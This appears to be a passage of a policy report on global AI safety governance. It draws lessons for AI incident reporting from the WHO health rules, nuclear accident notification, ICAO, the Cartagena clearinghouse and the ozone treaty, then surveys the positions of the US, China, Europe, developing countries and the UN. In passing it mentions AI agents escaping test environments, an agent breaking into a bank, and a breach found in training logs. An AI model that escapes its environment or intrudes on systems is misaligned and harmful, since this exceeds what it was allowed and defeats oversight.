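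In the Americas, WHO's regional office (PAHO, 2021) counted 73 events during the COVID-19 pandemic. National authorities were the first source for 51 of them, and the media for another 12. Governments verified eight of the 12 media reports, typically within a day or two, though one took 28 days. Requests to verify the other four had gone unanswered for months. Four is a small number, but governments with something to hide are also the most likely not to answer.

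Countries have been better at submitting required assessments than at prompt notification and verification. For 2023, 194 of 196 assessed their own readiness as required, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), which also notes continuing delays in both notification and verification.

### Two countries and one Ebola outbreak

On 5 May 2026 WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A laboratory identified a rare species of Ebola virus on 15 May, and WHO's director-general declared an international emergency the next day, when there were already 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths. WHO was still following up with the Congolese and Ugandan authorities about their official notifications at that point (WHO 2026), so the formal duty to notify had contributed little. The first 20 samples had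 tested negative on a standard Ebola test.

Genetic sequencing later indicated that the Ebola outbreak had begun three months before the government declared it (Semafor, *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says*, 2026). Perfect compliance with a 24-hour rule could have saved only a few days. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths.

Late detection was only one reason for this toll. In September, Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues found in *Characteristics and Monitoring of the 2026 Outbreak of Ebola Disease* (2026) that the response was still missing its targets for five basic measures, including contact tracing and isolation. Fighting in the region also kept health teams away from patients.

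Uganda did much better. An infected traveller crossed the border on 8 May, a community leader alerted the health ministry on 14 May, and officials completed the first response two days later. By 8 July the country had only 20 confirmed cases, 15 of them imported. This account comes from Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026), in *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*. It calls for some caution because Ugandan officials and their partners were reviewing their own work, and they measured time from the border crossing. They also complained that the two countries shared too little information.

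The review used the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible authority (usually national, not WHO) and seven days to complete the first response. The table compares two larger studies that used the same target. The first row combines results from *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* with percentages that Kayiwa and colleagues quote. The second row comes from *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*.

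| Events | Detected on time | Notified on time | Responded on time | Met all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 events in five countries | 54% | 71% | 49% | A minority |
| 1,435 events in Thailand, 2024–25 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

Two details from Thailand are relevant to AI. Officials reported 95% of events involving a special list of dangerous diseases on time, compared with 73% of all events. This supports Gomez and colleagues' proposal for a short list of AI incidents that must always be reported. None of the events in hotels met all three targets, possibly because hotels fear for their business or because guests leave before anyone can investigate.

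Countries have a similar reason to keep quiet about disease outbreaks. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and within days many governments had banned flights from the region. WHO advised countries not to close their borders over this year's Ebola outbreak, but it can't force them to comply.

WHO can't compel a full answer either. In October 2026 it asked Russia about reports that a worker at a plague research institute in Irkutsk had died of pneumonic plague. *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia* (Patnaik, 2026) reports that Russia denied any plague but said it had quarantined about 200 contacts. WHO spoke of "conflicting reports" and asked for more information.

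The system can work well when an outbreak is easy to see and confine. After WHO received a report on 2 May 2026 of severe illness aboard a cruise ship, health authorities identified a hantavirus and spent 42 days monitoring everyone who had been exposed. The outbreak ended with 13 cases and three deaths, according to WHO's *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026).

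### Nuclear accidents

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The convention requires the government of a country where radiation is released to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries at risk "forthwith" if the release could affect safety in another country. It sets no deadline in hours, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

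Since 1990 governments have also had a common scale for the severity of nuclear events, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Assessors consider the harm to people and the environment, the loss of control inside the plant, and the failure of backup protections. An event can therefore get a rating even if it hurt nobody, which would be useful for AI near misses.

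The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is better for explaining an accident than for managing one. The country where the accident happened sets the rating, often with poor information. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then raised it to 5, and did not raise it to 7 until a month after the earthquake. For this reason, an AI alert should not have to wait for an agreed severity score.

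There have been only two level-7 accidents, too few to calculate a meaningful success rate for the convention. In a smaller event in autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, at levels too low to endanger people there. No government admitted to being the source. Scientists used the measurements and wind patterns to trace the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility.

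Other countries learned of the radioactive releases in 1986 and 2017 because the radiation crossed their borders and their instruments could measure it. Much of the best evidence about AI incidents, by contrast, stays in the developer's logs.

### How aviation standards bind governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states and more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, on subjects from pilot licences to runway markings. A government that does not follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ, but ICAO cannot fine a country or ground an aircraft.

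Countries follow ICAO's standards mainly because their airlines want to fly abroad. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries must recognise each other's pilot licences and aircraft certificates if these were issued under rules that meet ICAO's minimum standards. They can refuse those issued under weaker rules.

ICAO has audited its member countries since 1999. The auditors examine how each government regulates aviation, for example whether it has enough trained inspectors and whether it checks airlines before licensing them. Many members don't fully meet ICAO's standards. In recent years countries have had, on average, about 70% of the elements that the auditors look for, and little more than half in accident investigation, one of the weakest areas.

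Thailand's experience shows how an audit can change behaviour. In 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious faults in how the country licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, ICAO published a warning in June, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. Thailand rebuilt its regulator and rechecked its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. The pressure to act on the auditors' evidence came from governments that controlled access to valuable routes.

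Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. ICAO deserves only part of the credit, since engines, simulators and air traffic control also improved, but common standards helped those improvements spread.

### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

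Under ICAO's rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent another accident. The country where an aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated it can take part. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one, if possible, within a year. Investigators work separately from any court case. The rules restrict the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements, though a national authority can decide that disclosure matters more.

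This makes people more willing to talk, but prosecutors and victims can still bring cases against companies using other evidence. The United States also has a confidential system for reporting smaller problems. NASA has run it since 1976 and has received more than two million reports. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. They send their reports to NASA, which does not regulate pilots and removes their names before sharing the lessons.

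Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show that learning about a danger is not enough without enforcement. The first, off Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. Within ten days, the US regulator warned airlines that a faulty sensor could make the aircraft push its nose down. Indonesian investigators published their preliminary report on time, but the aircraft kept flying. In March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia from the same basic cause, killing 157. Regulators grounded the model worldwide only after this second crash.

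The investigators had reported the danger quickly, but Boeing and its regulator had underestimated it. Boeing's own employees had also done much of the safety certification for the regulator. An AI incident board that could only publish lessons might also have its warnings underestimated, so it should be able to refer urgent findings to someone with the power to stop a deployment.

### A clearinghouse for genetically modified organisms

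The Cartagena Protocol, in force since 2003, governs trade in living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds. It created the Biosafety Clearing-House, a public website where the protocol's 173 parties must post their biosafety laws, their decisions on imports and releases, and summaries of the risk assessments behind those decisions. When a government approves a modified crop that may be traded for food or animal feed, it must post the decision within 15 days. A common format lets an official in a small country see how other countries judged the same crop.

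Governments have not kept the records complete. At their meetings, the parties have repeatedly urged members to post missing decisions and risk assessments. These gaps can at least be found, because approvals are official acts that appear in each country's own records. No comparable list exists for AI incidents. It is harder to judge whether the records are useful than whether they are complete, because counting website visits doesn't measure whether the information changed anyone's decision.

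Several large exporters of modified crops, including the United States, Canada and Argentina, never joined the protocol. Non-members can post information but have no duty to. In August 2006 the US government announced that traces of an unapproved modified rice had entered the commercial supply. The company responsible had told American officials almost three weeks earlier, but importers learned of it from the announcement. Some then restricted American rice. An AI clearinghouse without the United States or China would have the same problem on a larger scale.

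The Biosafety Clearing-House is therefore a good model for publishing routine information, such as laws, test results and release decisions, but a poor one for emergencies. Its useful records also describe organisms that change little over the years. A record of an AI model could be out of date after the next update unless it specified the exact version.

### Why the ozone rules tightened faster than the climate rules

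Both regimes began with a framework convention that imposed no limits on pollution. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate to protect the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the layer over Antarctica. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs, chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans. They signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

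Countries have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992 and added binding targets for richer countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

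The ozone and climate regimes both started with general duties, so that starting point can't explain the ozone success, which people who propose a framework convention for AI often hope to repeat. Several differences between the two regimes were more important.

- *The problem was smaller.* A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars, farms and factories in every country.
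- *Producers had something else to sell.* DuPont and its rivals could make money from substitutes. A coal company has no similar product to offer its customers.
- *Staying out was expensive.* Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this threat was central to the protocol's success.
- *Poorer countries received time and money.* They got an extra ten years for the first limits, and a special fund has since provided more than $4 billion.
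- *Members could tighten the rules quickly.* If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list. The change binds everyone after six months, without a new treaty. Members of the climate convention never agreed on voting rules, so they usually need consensus.

Outsiders could also check the result by measuring the gases in the air, without having to enter a factory. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

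### Does AI have the same advantages?

| Condition | Where it helped | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Ozone | Yes for frontier models, until someone publishes the weights |
| Damage that outsiders can detect | Ozone, nuclear accidents | Sometimes, but the best evidence is private |
| A commercial reason to comply | Aviation, ozone | Partly |
| Help for poorer countries | Ozone | Most proposals promise it |
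| Rules that members can tighten quickly | Ozone | Possible, but models change faster |

The most encouraging similarity between frontier AI and CFCs is the small number of producers. This helps less with AI than it did with CFCs, because people can download some models, whereas making CFCs required a chemical plant.

AI companies' commercial interest in shared safety rules is harder to assess. Airlines lose passengers after a crash, even a competitor's, and need foreign governments to accept their certificates. AI companies also need customers' trust and access to large markets. But a company that must hold back its best model may have no equally profitable substitute, and a competitor may gain customers in the meantime. The ozone rules, by contrast, required every producer to leave the same market.

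AI incidents can also be harder to attribute than air crashes. Crash investigators have wreckage, flight recorders and a known aircraft, but investigators of a cyberattack may not know whether an AI agent was involved, which model it used, or whether a person directed it. Outsiders have discovered some AI incidents, but nothing equivalent to an air-monitoring station regularly measures how often agents escape.

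The main weakness of these systems as a model for AI is that they change slowly. A new ICAO standard typically takes about two years. The latest amendments to the health regulations took more than 15 months to come into force after governments had adopted them, and Ramakrishnan notes that 11 countries rejected them. Even the six months for a faster CFC phase-out would be slow for AI, where test methods may need to change within weeks.

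The case for helping poorer countries is strongest in health. A government can't report an outbreak that its clinics fail to recognise. *The cost of blind spots* argues that the closure of the US aid agency USAID in 2025 weakened outbreak detection around the world. How much that contributed to the Ebola epidemic would be hard to prove, since conflict and an unsuitable test also delayed detection. For AI, the equivalent help might be an on-call team that can read an agent's logs for countries without their own experts.

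### Can these comparisons mislead?

The Carnegie Endowment observes that people have proposed many existing institutions as models for AI but have seldom examined in detail whether they fit. One danger is choosing only successful institutions as models. People are far more enthusiastic about copying aviation than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union violated on a huge scale. Yet AI and biology have important similarities. In both fields, the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons, and the work can take place in an ordinary building. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, but AI inspectors would need different methods for model weights, which are easy to copy.

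Another danger is crediting an institution with more than it did. The World Internet Conference recommends the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model for assessing risks, and credits it with helping to produce global consensus and coordinated action. The panel has assessed the science very well, but emissions still rose. A scientific panel on AI could likewise do excellent work that governments ignore.

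Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) suggests getting around the problem by asking which functions AI needs instead of which institution it most resembles. The report also points out that ICAO dates from the end of the Second World War, when governments were more willing to make formal treaties. Microsoft has an interest in the answer because it would be subject to any resulting rules, but its advice is sensible.

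Comparing safety systems by function still requires checking the conditions each one depends on. Blame-free investigation works in aviation partly because a government can secure the wreckage and the flight recorders. In AI, a promise not to assign blame would achieve little unless investigators had a legal right to developers' logs and developers were barred from deleting them.

WHO's right to act on unofficial reports depends less on such conditions and would be easier to copy. An AI clearinghouse could ask a company about a researcher's finding or a news story, set a deadline for the reply, and publish how many companies missed it. This would give outsiders somewhere to send evidence and other countries an early reason to look for the same problem, though it would not force an honest answer, as the case in Irkutsk shows.

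## Which governments want a common framework, and in what form?

Many governments want common rules for AI safety, but they disagree about who should write them, and no single legal form would satisfy them all. The United States rejects any world body with authority over AI and prefers voluntary pledges and direct deals. China wants the UN to have the central role. European governments and several other middle powers want governments to oversee frontier models. Developing countries ask for computing power, the capacity to test models themselves and a vote on the rules.

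### What the United States rejects and what it accepts

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has held the same position for more than a year. He told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he repeated this in New Delhi the following February, adding that bureaucracy and central control would stop AI from leading to a brighter future. The Center on International Cooperation quotes him telling the Council in September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which accepts that the dialogue will take place.

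The administration also offers an alternative, the Declaration on AI Opportunity, which Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented in Washington in June 2026 at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He called his approach "innovation sovereignty", meaning that a country's independence depends on its ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs, not on making every component at home. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said companies, not governments, had built America's technological lead, and dismissed global AI governance as a "myth". More than 20 countries supported the initiative.

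This position suits the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, because a world rule would restrict its companies more than anyone else's. But it also reflects a reasonable worry that American companies could obey a rule that a foreign rival quietly ignored, since a promise is harder to break in a country where courts, journalists and whistleblowers can expose the violation. That is a good reason to demand verification, but a weaker reason to have no common rules.

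In practice the administration has accepted quite a lot of cooperation, but it has consistently refused a body that could overrule it. It negotiated the White House Accord with six companies and an incident channel with China, and the United States still belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the attitude of other leaders, even Xi. "Isolated" fairly describes the American position in September's UN debates, but Trump signed the accord four days after the article appeared, and the supporters of Helberg's declaration presumably share at least part of the American view.

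### China and Russia

As recently as 2024, the United States supported a Chinese resolution on wider access to AI, which the UN General Assembly adopted. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, then described the UN as "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. China still takes that view. It does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

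At the Security Council in September 2026, Fu emphasized development as much as safety. He said that all countries should be free to choose their AI technology, warned against a "clique" that forces others to take sides, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also urged countries to promote open-source models. China has commercial and diplomatic reasons for this, since its companies publish many of the best downloadable models and a government that adopts one becomes less dependent on American suppliers. But open-source models also appeal to countries that can't afford to train their own.

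China also has a project outside the existing UN bodies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. It would promote joint work on AI, help poorer countries to benefit, and bring national rules closer together. The proposal did not include powers to inspect laboratories or stop the release of a model, so the organisation would be better placed to share benefits than to enforce limits. By June 2026 the project was prominent enough for Landau to attack it by name, and that summer Tabassi and colleagues wrote that China was still building an alternative to the UN forum. If many countries joined, China would have influence in both the UN and the new organisation.

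Some Americans see these efforts as a contest for influence. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes China's diplomats as being on the offensive. Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so a coalition of developing countries can pass a text over American objections. But the United States makes such an offensive easier if it stays away from the discussions.

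Russia wants the UN to host discussions about AI but leave decisions to individual states. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide on the controls for itself, according to Xinhua. He also called for inclusive, intergovernmental dialogue based on consensus. An intergovernmental process gives companies and campaign groups no formal role, although the companies have most of the information.

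### Europe, Britain and Singapore

France organised the September meeting of the Security Council and had to show that AI safety fell within the Council's responsibility for international peace and security. It argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain, including for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and asked countries to write rules together within the UN. The Council is a good place to draw attention to a danger, but it is poorly suited to adopting rules because the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution.

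European governments have made more progress with groups of willing countries. Finland and Norway led September's Call for Control, and France led the Paris Declaration in November. Two weeks after the Paris meeting, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the declaration, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That is twice as many countries as were on the first Dutch list.

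Macron also argued that agreeing to the declaration's principles should be a condition for access to markets. Companies can ignore a voluntary text with little consequence, but few could do without the European market. Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris, would have to accept the principles or lose access to that market. The EU would first need to write the condition into law. Even then, the text is so vague that a company could probably accept it without changing much. The US government might also treat the condition as a trade barrier, as it has done with other European rules for technology companies.

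The United Kingdom hopes to pursue a common framework through the G20, which it will lead in 2027. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that he would make control of AI central to the group's discussions and seek a single set of global standards. Britain's position has shifted since early 2025, when it joined the United States in declining to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit. The G20 is a sensible choice in that its members include the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil and the African Union. But it works by consensus and has no technical staff, so it could endorse standards that others had written but would struggle to write its own. Its 2019 AI principles contained no commitment specific enough to show that a member had broken it.

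Singapore has raised the possibility of a treaty. On 26 September, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that countries should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, adds that President Erdoğan of Türkiye made a similar call for a common legal framework. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money companies can make. He asked instead for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He compared such rules to traffic lights, which drivers understand the same way in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore.

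Balakrishnan also suggested an institution to set common technical standards and named two models, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The ITU coordinates radio frequencies and helps telephone networks work together, and countries mostly follow its rules because a network that can't connect to others is of little use. The IAEA also sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A government that would welcome an AI body like the ITU might refuse to admit inspectors from one like the IAEA. Singapore has left the choice open, which makes its proposal easier to support but gives negotiators little detail to work with so far.

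### Guterres's call in Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people attended, from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society, according to Xinhua. At the end, Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying the framework.

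Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres urged countries to develop the framework within a year. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes the framework he wants as "globally inclusive".

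Governments could agree on a short statement of duties within a year. They adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after Chernobyl, but that treaty dealt with one narrow task and didn't require them to agree on how to build a reactor. Common tests for AI models would take longer, especially if governments still had to decide who may see the results. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea, and a new secretary-general who needs American goodwill may have other priorities. Guterres also told the summit that there was no single model for managing AI risks, which leaves governments free to commit to very different things.

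The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, is more specific about money than about limits on models. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said that the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Still, the Finnish ministry summarised the main message in terms almost any government could agree with: AI should be human-centred and well governed, and more people should share in its benefits.

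### What developing countries ask for

The UN had presented the summit as a way to close the gap between the risks and many countries' ability to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A large part of that gap is that many countries have been absent from discussions on AI. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue on AI Governance had never taken part in one before. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the dialogue meets once a year and covers safety, developing countries' lack of capacity, and how national rules fit together. It gives small states a voice but cannot make binding rules.

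Mottley complained that small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them. In an interview at the summit, she agreed that an AI laboratory should have to pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to block the laboratory's models in an emergency. She argued that the terms of sale should let a buyer end access.

Her proposal would help if a hosted model that Barbadians were using became dangerous. It would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case, because OpenAI found that breach in its records of training and evaluation runs, and Australia could not switch off a run it didn't know about. A kill switch would also not stop a downloaded copy on someone else's computer. And Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company that disliked the condition could afford to leave. Caribbean governments would have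 a better chance if they bargained together, or if a larger market such as the EU wrote the same condition into law.

Participants in Bridgetown also wanted governments, businesses and philanthropists to give every country access to a basic amount of computing power. They suggested that neighbouring countries share pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The request is mainly about development, but it has some value for safety because evaluators need chips to test a downloadable model themselves. Testing usually needs far fewer chips than training, so even a modest regional pool could be useful.

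The request for testing capacity is the most closely connected to safety. Models still perform much worse in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them, according to a paper the UN's scientific panel released the day before the summit. The AI safety institutes' joint tests covered only ten languages and still found failures that an English test would have missed. A laboratory in California is unlikely to discover that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Barbadian creole, because few of its staff could read the answer. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to pay for this testing. Without it, a country might have to apply international standards while relying on the companies to say whether their models meet them.

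Developing countries do not all want the same thing. Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control and Sierra Leone signed the Paris Declaration, so all three were willing to work in European-led groups. Others suspect that safety rules will protect rich countries' companies from competition. Civil society groups go further in the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), which asked July's dialogue for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights, development and respect for the planet's limits. That approach would make the safety of frontier models one concern among several.

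Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, whose company profits when AI spreads, told the summit in a video message that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety" but that its spread, especially in the Global South, needed to speed up. Safety and faster adoption conflict less than they seem to, because most of the AI that a clinic or farm would use is far less capable than a frontier model.

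### Why dozens of governments voted against a UN text on AI

Within two days of the summit, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, passed a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Nine months earlier, in February, the General Assembly had approved the membership of the scientific panel with only the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). A reader comparing the two votes might conclude that support for international rules had collapsed.

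The stated reasons suggest otherwise. The draft would confirm the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civilian AI can help development. It also covers support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It is not a set of safety rules. The UN's press release, summarised in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), contains these explanations.

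- *The United States* said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches when it should have treated them all equally.
- *Ireland*, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment. It also accused the sponsors of trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun.
- *The United Kingdom* said that the vote itself showed a lack of consensus.
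- *Canada*, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said that its objections were mainly about procedure.
- *Mexico* voted in favour, but asked countries to respect the mandates that the panel and the dialogue already had.
- *Zambia* abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue.

Norway also voted against the draft, two months after it helped lead the Call for Control, which Canada and Australia had also signed. These governments do not oppose international safety rules as such, so not all 57 oppose a common framework. The American vote is consistent with a more general objection, but the United States' stated reason also concerned this particular draft.

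Russia denied that its draft would duplicate existing processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the main message was that AI is a technology for everyone, and that the supporting countries wanted a digital future that a few states and corporations could not dictate, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026) from Vesti, part of the Russian state broadcaster. Cuba argued that developing countries need a real role in creating AI, using it and setting its rules. These demands are popular, which helps explain the 79 votes. But Russia had told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus, and its own text passed with the support of fewer than half of the 183 governments that took part.

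UN votes often involve several disputes at once. On the same occasion, the committee approved a text on sand and dust storms by 179 votes to three. The United States could not support the text because it mentioned meetings in Tehran, an objection unrelated to dust storms themselves. The AI draft still has to go to the full General Assembly, which normally votes on the committee's texts in December.

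### Six possible forms

Governments could choose from at least six forms, and the table compares them as they would probably work for AI.

| Form | What it could do | How fast? | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty | Make principles and incident reporting binding, and create powers of verification | Usually several years, but months for a narrow subject | Nobody on paper, but any country can refuse to join |
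| Framework convention with later protocols | Set general duties and institutions first, then add standards and reporting rules | One to three years for the convention, longer for the protocols | Countries that join the convention but not the protocols |
| International agency | Set standards, collect incident reports and, with a strong enough mandate, inspect | Several years, unless an existing body takes on the work | Countries that refuse membership or inspections |
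| Club of willing states | Agree on principles, share standards and make them a condition for market access | Weeks or months | At present the United States, China and most developing countries |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Develop tests, compare results and exchange technical warnings | Months | China and every country without a capable institute |
| Bilateral deal | Exchange urgent warnings and agree on a few red lines | Weeks or months | Everyone else, including most possible victims |

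Estimates of how long a treaty would take come from other fields. Governments took more than three years to negotiate the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 without the United States. The climate convention took about 15 months of formal talks and almost two more years to come into force. The IAEA opened in 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it. By the time a similar agency for AI could hire its first inspector, the models its founders had debated would be obsolete. An office inside an existing organisation could start sooner, though with weaker powers.

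A framework convention appeals mainly because a reluctant government can join the general part and wait before accepting more. The United States ratified the UN climate convention in 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which contained the emissions targets. For AI, it might similarly accept a duty to cooperate and exchange warnings but refuse a protocol on testing. Such partial membership is still useful to other countries if the convention itself requires incident reporting, but even wide membership may achieve very little if everything of value is in the protocols.

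A club can move fastest on common standards because its members already agree on most things. It can also penalize companies that refuse to follow them by closing its markets to those companies, as Macron has suggested. But the two countries with the most advanced developers are outside the club. The institutes' network does include the United States, which makes it more valuable for technical work than its size suggests, but its members can't commit their governments to act on a test result.

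Several of these forms already operate side by side. The Center on International Cooperation distinguishes coalitions of like-minded countries, the narrow deal between the United States and China, and the UN's universal processes, where it thinks the other efforts might eventually meet. Singapore's institute belongs to the network, its government signed the Call for Control, and its foreign minister has suggested a convention. Joining several efforts is reasonable for a small country that doesn't know which will succeed. But if each group writes its own definition of a serious incident, companies will have to report the same AI escape in several formats.

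### Should the countries that build the models go first?

The countries with frontier developers could agree among themselves first and invite others later. The United States and China have authority over most of the leading companies, so an agreement between them would cover most of the models relevant to the gravest dangers. Two governments can also discuss details of hacking or weapons that they would never share with 193 governments. Their disagreement is the largest obstacle to a universal agreement, and if they could settle on even one rule, other governments would probably accept it quickly.

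Many other governments object that such rules would lack legitimacy. Guterres insists that the UN should lead because the whole world is represented there. But he admitted in Bridgetown that power is moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are not well equipped for this. Including more countries also has a practical purpose, because a government has less reason to enforce a rule it had no part in writing. Balakrishnan said that a lasting approach must give every country a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models, great wealth or large armies.

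The disagreement extends to the substance of the rules. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), governments and companies have no consensus on the risks, the safeguards those risks require or who should set them. Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, is more optimistic and thinks the roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. Both could be right, since the roadmap's existence does not oblige anyone to follow it.

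How much it matters that other countries are absent depends on the rule. If the United States and China required every developer to disconnect its test networks from the outside, the rule would work reasonably well even if Brazil and Nigeria had no say in it, because few frontier tests happen there. But suppose the two governments also banned publishing the weights of models with dangerous biological abilities. A company in a third country that reached the same level a year later could still publish its own weights, and anyone could download them. The ban would have delayed public access to such models by a year, which is useful, but it would need more members to last.

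An incident warning system should include many countries from the start. An agent can damage a computer in any country, and the victim needs to know whom to call even if its government has never trained a model. Australia discovered this, and a channel between the United States and China would not have alerted it. Small countries may also be the first to notice a failure in their own languages. There is little reason to exclude them, because a warning system reveals far fewer secrets than a joint evaluation of hacking abilities.

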